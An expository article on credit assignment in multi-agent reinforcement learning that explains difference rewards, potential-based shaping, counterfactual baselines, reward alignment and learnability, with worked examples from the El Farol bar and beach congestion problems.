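# Difference Rewards, Potential-Based Shaping and Counterfactual Baselines for Teams of Learning Agents

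## Teams of learning agents and the problem of credit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers have considered using it for satellite constellations, planetary rovers, data routing and road traffic. In many such systems, the designer cares about the team objective, G, a single number that rates the whole group's performance. But each agent learns from its own reward signal, its private reward, and has to infer from it how much its own behaviour contributed to a result that the other agents also affected. Researchers call this the multi-agent credit assignment problem. Difference rewards, potential-based shaping and counterfactual baselines are all attempts to solve it, and with each of them the designer has to ask whether agents that learn from individual signals still improve G.

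### The vocabulary

A robot that carries waste to a bin is an agent in the terms of *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026). It acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to them. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it is holding anything. The usual assumption is that the current state is enough to predict what comes next, without any earlier history. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the robot's policy might include going right with probability 0.9 when it is holding waste one square left of the bin.

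Rewards arrive step by step, and the agent's goal is their sum over time. The discounted return is that sum with each reward shrunk by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9 and the robot's only reward is 1 for a delivery two steps from now, its return is 0.81. A value function gives the average return an agent gets under a given policy, starting from a given state or from a given action in that state. If the robot makes that delivery half the time and otherwise earns nothing, the value of its present state is about 0.4.

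With a second robot, the standard model is a stochastic game, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Shapley in 1953. In each state, all agents act at once, each receives a reward, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. For example, two robots that enter a narrow doorway together both get stuck, so what happens next depends on both robots' actions.

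A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If the robots meet in a corridor and both keep right, neither gains by switching sides alone. The same is true if both keep left, even if keeping left takes them through a puddle that slows both down. One equilibrium can therefore be worse for every agent than another. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes agents stuck at equilibria that all of them would leave if they could agree to change policies together.

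### Which action, and whose

Even a single learner has a credit problem. A player who wins a game of checkers may not know which of the many moves won it, and some may have done harm. In robot soccer, it can also be unclear what one player contributed to the team's win. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call the first problem temporal credit assignment (credit over time) and the second structural credit assignment (credit among agents).

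Assigning credit among one agent's moves and assigning credit among a team's members are more closely related problems than they look. Agogino and Tumer take a task with one agent and many steps, and assign a separate decision-maker to every state. Each decision-maker chooses, once, the action to take if the agent reaches its state, and the agent follows these choices. This turns one learner's sequence of moves into a single joint move by a team, so the problem of crediting each move becomes one of crediting each decision-maker's choice. Some familiar single-agent learning methods then correspond to particular private rewards for the decision-makers.

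In practice most teams face both questions together, since a soccer match has many players and many moves. They also face a complication that the lone checkers player doesn't. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) works with independent learners, which treat all other agents as part of the environment. Because the other agents are also learning, that environment keeps changing, so an action that earned a high reward last week may earn a low one this week. Each agent could instead learn a value for every combination of everyone's actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

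### A crowded bar and a crowded beach

Much of the early work uses one small test problem, simple enough to check by hand. It descends from the "El Farol" bar problem, for which *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) cites W. B. Arthur's 1994 article in an economics journal. In the original problem, each person decides whether to go to a bar, and going is the right choice only if attendance stays below a set capacity. No forecast that everyone shares can come true, because if everyone expects an empty bar they all go and fill it, and if everyone expects a crowd they all stay at home.

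Wolpert and Tumer changed the choice from whether to go to when. Each agent picks one of seven nights of the week. A night with x visitors is worth

$$v(x) = x\,e^{-x/c}$$

and G for the week is the sum of v over the seven nights. (Their general version also gives each night a weight; here all weights are 1.) The parameter c sets the ideal attendance. With few visitors the bar is dull, with many it is overcrowded, and v peaks at exactly x = c. For c = 6, a night with six visitors is worth 2.21 and a night with 24 is worth 0.44.

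The beach version keeps the formula but replaces nights with sections of beach. The agents are tourists who start spread along the beach and, five times in an episode, stay put or move one section left or right. This adds some credit assignment over time, whereas a week at the bar involves a single choice. Malialis and colleagues used this version, as did Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017) in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Malialis and colleagues give the best possible G on the beach as 11.04; the other values of G in the table follow from the formula.

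| | Bar | Beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 168 | 100 |
| Places | 7 nights | 6 sections |
| Ideal attendance c | 6 | 6 |
| Best arrangement | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 6 on each of five sections, 70 on the other |
| Best G | 13.24 | 11.04 |
| G when agents spread evenly | 3.08 | about 6.2 |

The team does best by overcrowding one night and keeping the other six at their optimal attendance. This is because every agent must attend some night, and there are four times as many agents as the bar can optimally hold across all seven nights. The value of an overcrowded night falls towards zero but never below it, so the 132nd visitor to that night does practically no further harm.

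That is a feature of the test problem more than of real bars or roads. Rădulescu and colleagues also object that such benchmarks treat the places as independent, while a driver who picks one route through a road network adds traffic to every route that shares a segment with it. Results from the bar and the beach are good evidence of how a reward works, but weaker evidence of how well it would do in traffic.

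### Two obvious rewards

The simplest choice is a team reward, where every agent receives G. No agent can then raise its own reward at the team's expense. But this reward is noisy. An agent can earn more after a bad action, or less after a good one, because of how the others acted.

This happens easily in the bar problem. Suppose an agent leaves the written-off night and joins a night that already has its ideal six. The value of that night drops from 2.21 to 2.18, which lowers G by about 0.03. In the same week, another agent leaves a night of eight for the written-off night, which raises G by about 0.07. Everyone's reward rises by about 0.04, including the reward of the agent whose move lowered G. With 168 agents trying things out at once, a single agent's effect is hard to find in the total.

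The other obvious choice is a local reward, L, which depends only on the part of the system that the agent touches or observes. For the waste robots, *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of rewarding each robot for the number of items it brought to the bin. This signal is much less noisy, but it encourages greed. A robot gains by taking an item that another robot was about to pick up, even though the floor is no cleaner as a result.

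The literature uses two easily confused versions of the local reward for the bar problem. Wolpert and Tumer divide the night's value equally among its visitors, so each gets v(x)/x = e^(−x/c). In the beach papers, every visitor to a section gets that section's whole value v(x). Both versions can reward an agent for lowering the team's reward G. In the best arrangement, each of the 132 agents on the written-off night receives practically zero under either version. If one of them moves to a night of six, it gets 0.31 as an equal share or 2.18 as the whole value, while G falls by 0.03. The other 131 agents have the same incentive to move.

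With equal shares, somebody on the busier night gains by switching whenever one night has at least two more visitors than another, so the switching stops only when every night has 24 visitors. This even spread is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would become the 25th visitor on another night. It gives the team 3.08, when 13.24 was possible. Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons, in which each party's pursuit of its own gain ruins a shared resource.

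The simulation results match the arithmetic. When Wolpert and Tumer trained agents on equal shares, G, averaged over 50 runs, was very poor and got worse as learning went on. Agents trained on the team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but slowly. The team reward did less well on the beach, where both Malialis and colleagues and Rădulescu and colleagues found that agents trained on G or L finished below those trained on any of the other rewards compared. The five moves per episode may be part of the reason, since a beach agent has to sort out its own sequence of moves as well as everyone else's.

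So a designer would like a private reward that is as free of noise from other agents' actions as L and as well aligned with the team's objective as G, and Wolpert and Tumer set out to find one.

### Where the methods came from

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, named their research programme "collective intelligence". *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, May 1999) is an early statement of it. Wolpert and Tumer assume that individual learners are fairly good at getting whatever reward they are given, and look for rewards that will make G large when every agent pursues its own. They call this an inverse problem because the designer starts from what the group should do and looks for the incentives, whereas most of economics and game theory predicts what a group will do under given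 incentives.

They also saw that an engineer has more freedom than a legislator. Antitrust law has to work with the preferences people already have, whereas the designer of a team of programs can choose each agent's entire motivation.

By 2002 the preferred word was "collectives". In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) list packet routing over a data network, the bar problem and data downloads from satellites as earlier successes, nearly all of them with rewards for a single time step. Their own test used a grid where agents collect tokens over many steps, a stand-in for rovers that gather rock samples on Mars. This line of work centres on a private reward called the difference reward.

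Potential-based shaping also dates from 1999, but it comes from research on a single learner, where the aim was to speed up learning with extra rewards without changing which policy is best. Researchers later applied it to several learners. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) followed in 2017, when the agents were already neural networks. The credit problem has since reappeared in teams of language models, where, for example, one model assigns work to several specialists. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that credit in such systems has to be split across agents as well as across time.

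### What a method changes

Difference rewards, potential-based shaping and counterfactual baselines are easy to confuse because each involves a comparison or a subtraction. Looking at what happens to the reward in each method helps to tell them apart.

A difference reward gives the agent G minus what G would have been without the agent's contribution, instead of G or L. This changes what the agents are maximising, so in game-theoretic terms they are playing a new game, and the designer has to check that doing well in it is still good for the team.

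Shaping keeps the existing reward and adds a term. A waste robot might get a small bonus for each step towards the bin, as well as the reward for delivery. Such a bonus mostly changes when the reward arrives, but a poorly designed one can also change what the agent learns to do. For example, a robot that is rewarded for every approach and loses nothing for backing away can collect a lot of reward by going back and forth. Potential-based shaping restricts the bonus to rule this out.

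With a counterfactual baseline, agents still learn from the unmodified team reward. When the policy is a neural network, the learning algorithm uses sampled experience to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase the expected return. COMA subtracts a baseline within this estimate to make it less noisy. It computes the baseline using a centralised critic, a value estimator that takes all the agents' actions as input during training and is not used once they are deployed.

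## When a private reward agrees with the team objective

An agent learns whatever raises its private reward, so the designer wants anything that raises that reward to raise G too. Wolpert and Tumer define this condition in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. For any two situations that differ only in the behaviour of agent i, agent i's private reward must be higher in one exactly when G is higher in that one. If this holds for every agent, they call the system factored, and each private reward in it is an aligned reward.

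The condition is easiest to write down for a one-shot game, in which all agents act once and at the same time. Let a_i be agent i's action, a_−i the actions of everyone else, and g_i agent i's private reward. Then g_i is aligned if, for any two actions a_i and a′_i and whatever the others do,

$$g_i(a_i,a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i',a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i,a_{-i}) > G(a_i',a_{-i})$$

A change in an agent's action raises its private reward if and only if it raises the team objective G. The agent therefore can't gain from a change that leaves G the same, and any change that alters G also alters its reward.

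The condition does not restrict how large one agent's reward is relative to another's, so one robot may receive rewards in the hundreds and its neighbour fractions. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, points out that a move can raise one agent's aligned reward, and therefore G, while lowering the private rewards of others.

Wolpert also proves which rewards qualify. A private reward is aligned if and only if, once the others' actions are fixed, it is a strictly increasing function of G:

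$$g_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = \Phi_{a_{-i}}\big(G(a_i,a_{-i})\big)$$

The function Φ may differ with a_−i. Any reward of this form is aligned because a strictly increasing function preserves order. No other reward is aligned. When the others' actions are fixed, two actions that give the same G must give the same private reward, so the private reward depends on the agent's action only through G. A higher G must also give a higher private reward, so the private reward is a strictly increasing function of G.

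The team reward is the trivial case, where Φ leaves G unchanged. It stays aligned no matter how one agent's action affects the others. Rewards in a more useful family subtract from G a term that depends only on the other agents, and may also multiply the result by a positive factor that depends only on them. Difference rewards belong to this family because they subtract the value G would have had if the agent had taken a default action.

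### The local reward on the beach

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues' *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses a beach with 100 agents, five sections and an ideal attendance of c = 7. The local reward gives each agent the whole value v(x) of its section. Suppose one agent can join either a section with six others or one with three others.

If the agent joins the six, that section's total is 2.575, and the agent receives all of it. If it joins the three, it receives 2.259, so an agent trained on L joins the six. But the section of six already had a total of 2.546, so the agent adds only 0.03 to G. Joining the three would have raised that section's total from 1.954 to 2.259, adding 0.30. G is therefore about 0.28 lower than if the agent had joined the three.

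This fails even though L is also "G minus something", because the amount subtracted is the total value of all the other sections, which depends on the section the agent picks. If the agent joins the six, the amount subtracted is 1.954, the value of the section it passed over. Joining the three is the better choice, but it raises that amount by 0.59, to 2.546.

With equal shares, the other version of the local reward, the agent would get 0.368 for joining the six and 0.565 for joining the three, so it would choose correctly. Equal shares are still not aligned, because a single failure breaks the condition and they fail in the bar problem's best arrangement, where they lead agents to leave the written-off night.

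Devlin and colleagues trained agents on this beach for 20,000 episodes, with one move per episode and 30 runs per reward. Agents trained on L did poorly, those trained on G did significantly better, and those trained on the difference reward did significantly better still. Alignment can explain why L came last, but not the gap between G and the difference reward, because both are aligned.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

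Game theorists study alignment under the name of potential games. As Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, defines it, an exact potential is a single function P of everyone's actions such that, whenever one agent changes its action alone, the change in its reward equals the change in P. An ordinal potential needs only to rise exactly when the mover's reward rises. So the private rewards in a one-shot game are all aligned if and only if G is an ordinal potential of that game. (These game potentials have nothing to do with shaping potentials, which are numbers that a designer attaches to states.)

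Now suppose that each agent receives G minus some term h_i that doesn't depend on its own action:

$$g_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - h_i(a_{-i})$$

If agent i switches from a′_i to a_i while the others stay put, its reward changes by

$$\begin{aligned}
& g_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - g_i(a_i',a_{-i}) \\
&= \big[G(a_i,a_{-i}) - h_i(a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i',a_{-i}) - h_i(a_{-i})\big] \\
&= G(a_i,a_{-i}) - G(a_i',a_{-i})
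\end{aligned}$$

When one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the subtracted term cancels, so the agent's private reward changes by the same amount as the team reward G. This makes G an exact potential of the game with private rewards. The same moves are therefore improvements in both games, and the same joint actions are Nash equilibria. This also holds when agents choose at random, because the subtracted term still cancels after averaging over the others' actions.

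When agents change their actions one at a time, and each change raises the reward of the agent making it, a potential also guarantees that G rises with each change. The group can therefore never return to a joint action it has left. If the number of joint actions is finite, the changes must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

If 20 agents start on each of the five sections of Devlin and colleagues' beach, an agent rewarded with L that moves to another section sees its reward fall from 1.15 to 1.05, so everyone stays. The same move raises G by 0.007, because the section left with 19 agents gains slightly more than the section with 21 loses. An agent whose aligned reward is G minus a term its own choice doesn't affect therefore gains 0.007 by moving, and the next agent has a reason to follow it. If agents could pick any section freely, the improving moves would end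 only when four sections had seven agents each and the fifth had 72. G would then be 10.30, compared with 5.74 for the even spread.

Alignment is also useful before the agents reach an equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, rate an action by the share of the agent's alternatives that would have given the agent a lower reward. If an agent's reward is aligned, each action has the same rating on private reward as on G, even if it isn't the agent's best action. For example, an action that beats 60% of the alternatives on private reward beats the same 60% on G.

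Some other rewards that satisfy Wolpert's theorem are less safe than a subtraction, because the theorem compares definite situations, whereas a learner usually has to average over what the others might do. Suppose a rover can survey a nearby crater, for a G of 4, or a distant one, for a G of 10 if a second rover relays the data and 0 if it doesn't. The second rover relays the data half the time, so the distant crater is worth 5 on average and is the better choice. A reward equal to the square root of G is aligned, because it strictly increases with G. But it gives the first rover 2 for the nearby crater and an average of 1.58 for the distant one, so the rover learns to choose the nearby crater.

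### What alignment leaves open

Everything so far concerns one agent that moves while the others hold still. Learning agents seldom take turns. Suppose that three sections of the beach have seven visitors, one has six and the last has 73. If one agent leaves the crowded section for the section with six, G rises by 0.03. If ten agents have the same idea in the same step, G falls by 0.91. (There is a nastier possibility as well, in which agents that change together all gain while G falls.)

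Agents that share G can also fail to settle on one of several equally good plans. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a central planner may treat such a team as one large agent that picks a joint action. The planner's calculation gives the correct optimal value, but it doesn't show which of several optimal joint actions each independent learner will choose. If two robots meet at a doorway, either can go first with equally good results, but they collide if both do.

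Even when individual learners reach an equilibrium, there is no guarantee that it is the best joint policy, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues observe in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A small example shows this. Two sites, A and B, are worth 1 each, and G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent takes. Agent 1 may take A or B. Agent 2 may take A or do nothing.

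| G | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 takes A | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 2 | 1 |

Suppose each agent's reward is its marginal contribution, which is G minus what G would be without that agent. If agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is idle, agent 1 receives 1 and would also receive 1 at B. Agent 2 receives 0 and would still receive 0 at A, because agent 1 already occupies that site. Neither agent can gain by changing its action alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but G is 1 here and the optimum is 2.

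This equilibrium relies on ties, so in practice an agent might leave it by accident. A slight change to the numbers removes the ties. Suppose A is worth 1.01 and agent 2's option of doing nothing is replaced by a site C worth 0.01. With agent 1 at A and agent 2 at C, G is 1.02, and either agent would lose 0.01 by switching alone. If both switched, G would be 2.01.

No aligned reward can remove such a trap, because under any aligned reward the pure-strategy equilibria are exactly the joint actions where no agent can raise G by changing its action alone. Wolpert describes these as maxima along each agent's own direction, but G may still rise if several agents change their actions at once.

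#### How poor an equilibrium can be

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that under marginal-contribution rewards, every equilibrium reaches at least half the best possible G for a broad class of problems, those in which G is monotone, submodular and zero when no agent acts. Monotone means that an extra agent's action never lowers G. Submodular means that an action never adds more to G when other agents are doing more.

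The argument compares an equilibrium with the best joint action, and it goes roughly as follows:

- Imagine that the agents carry out their equilibrium actions and, on top of those, their actions from the best plan. By monotonicity, this is worth at least as much as the best plan alone.
- By submodularity, the best-plan actions together add no more than the sum of what each agent could earn by switching to its own best-plan action.
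- At an equilibrium, no agent could earn more by switching than it earns already. So the addition is at most the sum of the agents' current rewards.
- By submodularity again, the current rewards sum to at most the current G.

The best G is therefore at most twice the equilibrium G. The two-site case meets all the conditions. Sending another agent never uncovers a site, and a second visitor to A adds 0 where the first added 1. At the poor equilibrium the current rewards are 1 and 0, so the best G can be at most 1 + 1 = 2, and the optimum reaches this bound. These rewards therefore cannot, in general, guarantee more than half of the best G.

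In the beach problem, G is neither monotone nor submodular. It isn't monotone because an eighth visitor lowers a section's value from 2.575 to 2.551. It isn't submodular because, beyond 15 visitors, each newcomer does less harm than the one before. Vetta's bound therefore doesn't apply. Yet on Devlin and colleagues' beach, with free choice of section, G is at its maximum whenever no single visitor can raise it by moving, so a problem that fails both conditions may still have only good equilibria.

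A designer who cares most about the worst case might do better with a reward that isn't quite aligned. In *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) show that optimally designed private rewards guarantee 1 − κ/e of the optimum, where e is about 2.718. The curvature κ, between 0 and 1, measures how far an action's contribution can shrink because of what others do. In the two-site example, the contribution can shrink to nothing, so κ is 1 and the guarantee is 63%. Every aligned reward has an equilibrium there worth half the optimum, so a reward with a 63% guarantee can't be aligned.

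That can help, for example, when two agents at the same site receive 0.4 each. Agent 2 then stops idling and goes to A, even though this adds nothing to G. Agent 1's reward drops from 1 to 0.4, so it moves to B, and the team reaches the optimum. In other cases, the same rule hurts the team. Suppose both agents choose between a site worth 10 and a site worth 1, and two agents at the same site each receive 40% of the site's value. Both go to the richer site for 4 each, and G is 10. Under marginal contributions, the second agent would receive nothing there, so it would take the other site and raise G to 11.

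### Partial alignment

Wolpert's condition is all or nothing, and he noted that this is a limitation. Among the graded versions he suggested is the probability that a random change in one agent's move shifts G and the private reward in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, use a measure of this kind. They take a situation z, sample situations z′ that differ from it only in agent i's part, and compute the share of pairs for which the two rewards agree:

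$$F_{g_i}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z)-g_i(z'))\,(G(z)-G(z'))\big]}{\sum_{z'} 1}$$

Here u is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when both rewards go up or both go down.

As a numerical example, suppose that the other 99 agents on the beach have spread over its five sections as shown below, and that the last agent may join any section. As before, c = 7.

| Others on the section | Local reward, whole value | Local reward, equal share | Change in G from joining |
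| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.259 | 0.565 | +0.305 |
| 6 | 2.575 | 0.368 | +0.029 |
| 10 | 2.285 | 0.208 | −0.111 |
| 20 | 1.046 | 0.050 | −0.103 |
| 60 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | −0.001 |

Of the ten pairs that five sections make, the whole-value reward orders five as G does, so its degree of alignment over these pairs is 0.5, no better than chance. The equal-shares reward orders seven as G does. The three it gets wrong all involve the crowded sections, where that reward is highest if an agent joins the least crowded, while G falls least if the agent joins the most crowded.

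The measure gives every mistake the same weight. The team loses 0.42 if the agent joins ten others instead of three, but only 0.008 if it joins ten instead of twenty. A reward that leads to a few large mistakes can therefore score better than one that leads to many small ones.

Ties are a more awkward problem. Agogino and Tumer state that the team reward has a degree of 1, but their formula counts a pair with equal G as a disagreement. At the poor equilibrium with the two sites, each agent's only alternative leaves G unchanged, so the team reward would score 0 for agreement with itself. Setting u to 1 at zero wouldn't fix this, because a private reward that never changed would then get a perfect score. It seems better to count a tie as agreement only when both rewards tie.

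Agogino and Tumer applied the measure to 30 simulated rovers that observe points of interest on a plane. Only the closest observation of each point counts towards G, whereas the selfish reward counts all of a rover's own observations, even when another rover is closer. They sampled the measure in states that rovers reached with random actions, and mapped the results by how near a rover was to points of interest and to other rovers. The selfish reward had low alignment with G overall, and in one region of the map it disagreed with G more often than expected by chance. Some of that may come from ties, since a rover that is never the closest can move without affecting G.

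States reached by random actions may also differ from those that trained agents visit, though Agogino and Tumer found little difference in a preliminary check. But measuring the rewards' properties is fast. In the harder version of the task, where the points of interest change from episode to episode, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) reports that this identified good rewards about 100 times faster than running full simulations.

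A reward doesn't have to be fully aligned to work well. Devlin and colleagues also trained four agents on a grid with four points of interest, one worth 5 and the others worth 1. Again, only the best observation of each point counts towards G, while L rewards every agent for its own observations. L is not aligned, since a second agent beside the most valuable point can receive 5 without adding anything to the team's total. Yet agents trained on L matched those trained on the difference reward on a 10-by-10 grid, and did significantly better than them on a 100-by-100 grid where 5% of actions failed.

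These episodes ran for 50 and 250 steps, and alignment at each step guarantees less over a sequence of steps than in a one-shot game. Devlin and colleagues' own explanation is that the four agents rarely got in each other's way, and that each could quickly tell from L which of its actions had worked.

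## How clearly an agent can see its own effect

The team reward and the difference reward are both fully aligned, so *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) concludes that choosing between them requires another criterion. Wolpert and Tumer use learnability, which is how strongly a private reward responds to the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's.

The learnability of agent i's reward is the ratio of signal to noise in that reward, both measured from the same joint action. The signal is the average size of the change in the reward over many random changes to agent i's action, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The noise is the same average when all the other agents' actions change at random and agent i's action stays fixed.

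Wolpert and Tumer also define a version for very small changes, called differential learnability:

$$\lambda_i(g_i) = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

The symbols are the same as in the definition of alignment, except that actions are now numbers that can vary smoothly. The numerator contains the rate at which the reward changes when only a_i changes, and the denominator contains the corresponding rate for each of the other agents' actions. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared rates. If G is the sum of 101 agents' actions, every rate is 1, and the differential learnability of the team reward is 1/√100, or 0.1.

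Differential learnability is informative only when comparing two rewards for the same agent in the same situation, because its value depends on the choice of units. Measuring a rover's position in centimetres instead of metres, for example, shrinks the numerator by a factor of 100 without changing anything else. The measure also drops to zero at the agent's best action, where small changes to the action no longer affect the reward, so Wolpert and Tumer recommend averaging it over a range of situations.

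### What noise costs in trials

Suppose G is the sum of independent contributions from 101 agents, and each contribution varies with a standard deviation of 1 as the agents explore. One agent has two actions, and the better one adds 1 more to G than the other. How many times must the agent try each action to find out which is better?

The variances of the other 100 contributions add up to 100, so the others put noise with a standard deviation of 10 into the team reward. If the agent tries each action n times and compares the two averages, the standard error of the difference is

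$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{n} + \frac{10^2}{n}} = 10\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a difference of 1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.5. This gives n = 800, so the agent needs 800 trials of each action. With a reward that leaves out the other agents' contributions, it needs one trial of each, provided that the same action always contributes the same amount.

The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of other agents, from 80 of each action in a team of 11 to 8,000 in a team of 1,001. These figures hold only if the others behave the same way on average throughout. In a team of learners, 800 trials may be long enough for the others to change their policies, so that the early trials provide little information about the present team.

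Wolpert and Tumer point out that noise also hurts an agent that has finished learning. The agent still has to act before it knows what the others will do, so the action that is best on average may be wrong in a particular case. This uncertainty hurts the agent less when its reward depends less on what the others do.

### The bar experiments of 1999

Wolpert and Tumer's first difference reward was the "wonderful life" reward, which takes its name from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. In the bar problem, it is G minus what G would have been if the agent had stayed at home. The other six nights cancel, which leaves

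$$D_i = v(x) - v(x-1)$$

where x is the attendance on the night the agent picked. An agent that leaves the written-off night for a night of six receives −0.03, whatever the rest of the bar's customers do on other nights. If it had stayed, it would have received practically zero. It also needs to know only one night's attendance, whereas the team reward requires all seven.

Wolpert and colleagues compared this reward with the team reward and with equal shares of each night's value. Each of the 168 agents kept an estimate of the reward for each night. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it had received. It then picked its next night at random, with better odds for nights with higher estimates. A temperature parameter set how random the picks were, and it fell over time. The learning settings were the same for all three rewards.

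When all seven nights counted equally, agents on the team reward took 6,500 weeks to converge to the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents on the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night had any value, agents on the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those on the difference reward. Equal shares failed in this version too, because any share of the valuable night is better than nothing, so every agent had a reason to go.

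Another experiment varied the number of agents in the one-night version and measured performance at week 2,000. Equal shares did badly at every group size. The team reward did well in small groups but worse as the group grew, while group size hardly affected the difference reward.

#### How much noise the subtraction removes

A theorem that Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, use to explain such results compares the differential learnability of the two rewards:

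$$\frac{\lambda_i(D_i)}{\lambda_i(G)} = \frac{\lVert \partial G/\partial a_{-i} \rVert}{\lVert \partial G/\partial a_{-i} - \partial G_0/\partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

Here G₀ is what G would be if agent i took the default action. Agent i can't affect G₀, so both rewards have the same signal and differ only in noise. The gain is large when the other agents affect G in nearly the same way whether or not agent i is there.

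Suppose the bar has 24 visitors every night. An extra visitor on any night then lowers G at a rate of 0.0549. If agent i stayed at home, the rate on its night would be 0.0613. The difference between the rates with and without agent i is 0.0064 on that night and zero on the other six. This makes the noise from the agent's own night 8.6 times smaller, and removing the noise from the other nights reduces the total by a further factor of √7, so the noise is about 23 times smaller overall.

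Wolpert and colleagues put this ratio at about 11. Their formula gives 11 for a bar with 84 agents and an ideal attendance of 3, but 23 for the experiment's 168 agents and ideal attendance of 6. The published figure may therefore come from a smaller version of the problem.

The formula also lets attendance rise on one night without falling on another, although real agents can only switch nights. A direct calculation avoids this problem. If the agents pick nights at random, G varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The difference reward of an agent that keeps going on the same night varies about a ninth as much, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. Since the number of trials needed depends on the square of the noise, this agent should need roughly 80 times fewer. The measured speed-up of more than 30 times is smaller, but an agent has to spend some weeks trying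 out the nights even when its reward has no noise.

### Two properties, neither enough alone

The table compares the three rewards for the version in which all nights count. The learnability figures are rough calculations for agents that pick nights at random, and the last column comes from Wolpert and colleagues.

| Reward | Depends on attendance on | Alignment | Learnability | Average G at week 2,000 |
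| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | all seven nights | full | about 0.1 | 6.01 |
| Equal share | the agent's own night | partial | about 1 | 3.25 |
| Difference reward | the agent's own night | full | about 1 | 13.05 |

Equal shares are about as learnable as the difference reward, because both depend only on how many agents turn up on one night. Agents trained on equal shares learn quickly, but they learn to spread out evenly, which is bad for the team. A more extreme case is a reward of 1 for going on Tuesday and 0 otherwise. It is perfectly learnable because it depends only on the agent's own choice, but all 168 agents would learn to go to the bar on Tuesday, and G would be practically zero.

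Equal shares also guarantee that any change that raises every agent's reward raises G, because the shares add up to G. Wolpert and Tumer considered this guarantee as a design criterion and rejected it, using rush-hour traffic as their example. If G is the sum of how well all the drivers do, anything that helps every driver raises G, yet drivers who each look for the fastest way home still cause a jam. The guarantee only covers changes that benefit everyone, and an individual driver has no reason to limit itself to those.

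The team reward has the opposite weakness. It leads an agent to the right answer given enough time, but learning is more delicate in the meantime. In a later bar experiment with 60 agents, Wolpert and Tumer found that the team reward gave worse results than the better difference rewards and was more sensitive to the choice of temperature.

A reward that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly learnable does not always exist. Suppose two agents each pick a number between −1 and 1, and G is the product of the two. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent can depend only on its own number. But a higher number raises G if the second agent's number is positive and lowers G if it is negative, so no such reward is aligned. The difference reward doesn't help here, because with a default action of 0 the subtracted term is always 0 and the agent receives G with all its noise.

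Wolpert and Tumer advise accepting a compromise in such cases, and giving alignment more weight as the agents get closer to an equilibrium. A slightly misaligned reward may do little harm while agents are still discarding terrible actions, but near the end it can make them settle on the wrong actions.

### When an agent's effect spreads to others

In the standard bar problem, an agent's pick has little effect on what the others do, so removing only that agent from the comparison is enough. Wolpert and Tumer also built a version where this fails. Each leader has two followers, who must attend on the night the leader picks, and G is the sum of a value for each such group.

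Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, with night 0 as the default. A group is worth 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1. When the leader picks night 1, a difference reward that resets only the leader compares the result with a case where the leader is on night 0 and the followers are on night 1. This case never happens, but the formula for G still gives it a value, say 2. The leader then receives 1 − 2 = −1 for night 1 and 0 − 0 = 0 for night 0, so it learns to pick night 0. If the comparison also resets the followers, the leader receives 1 − 0 = 1 for night 1 and learns to pick it.

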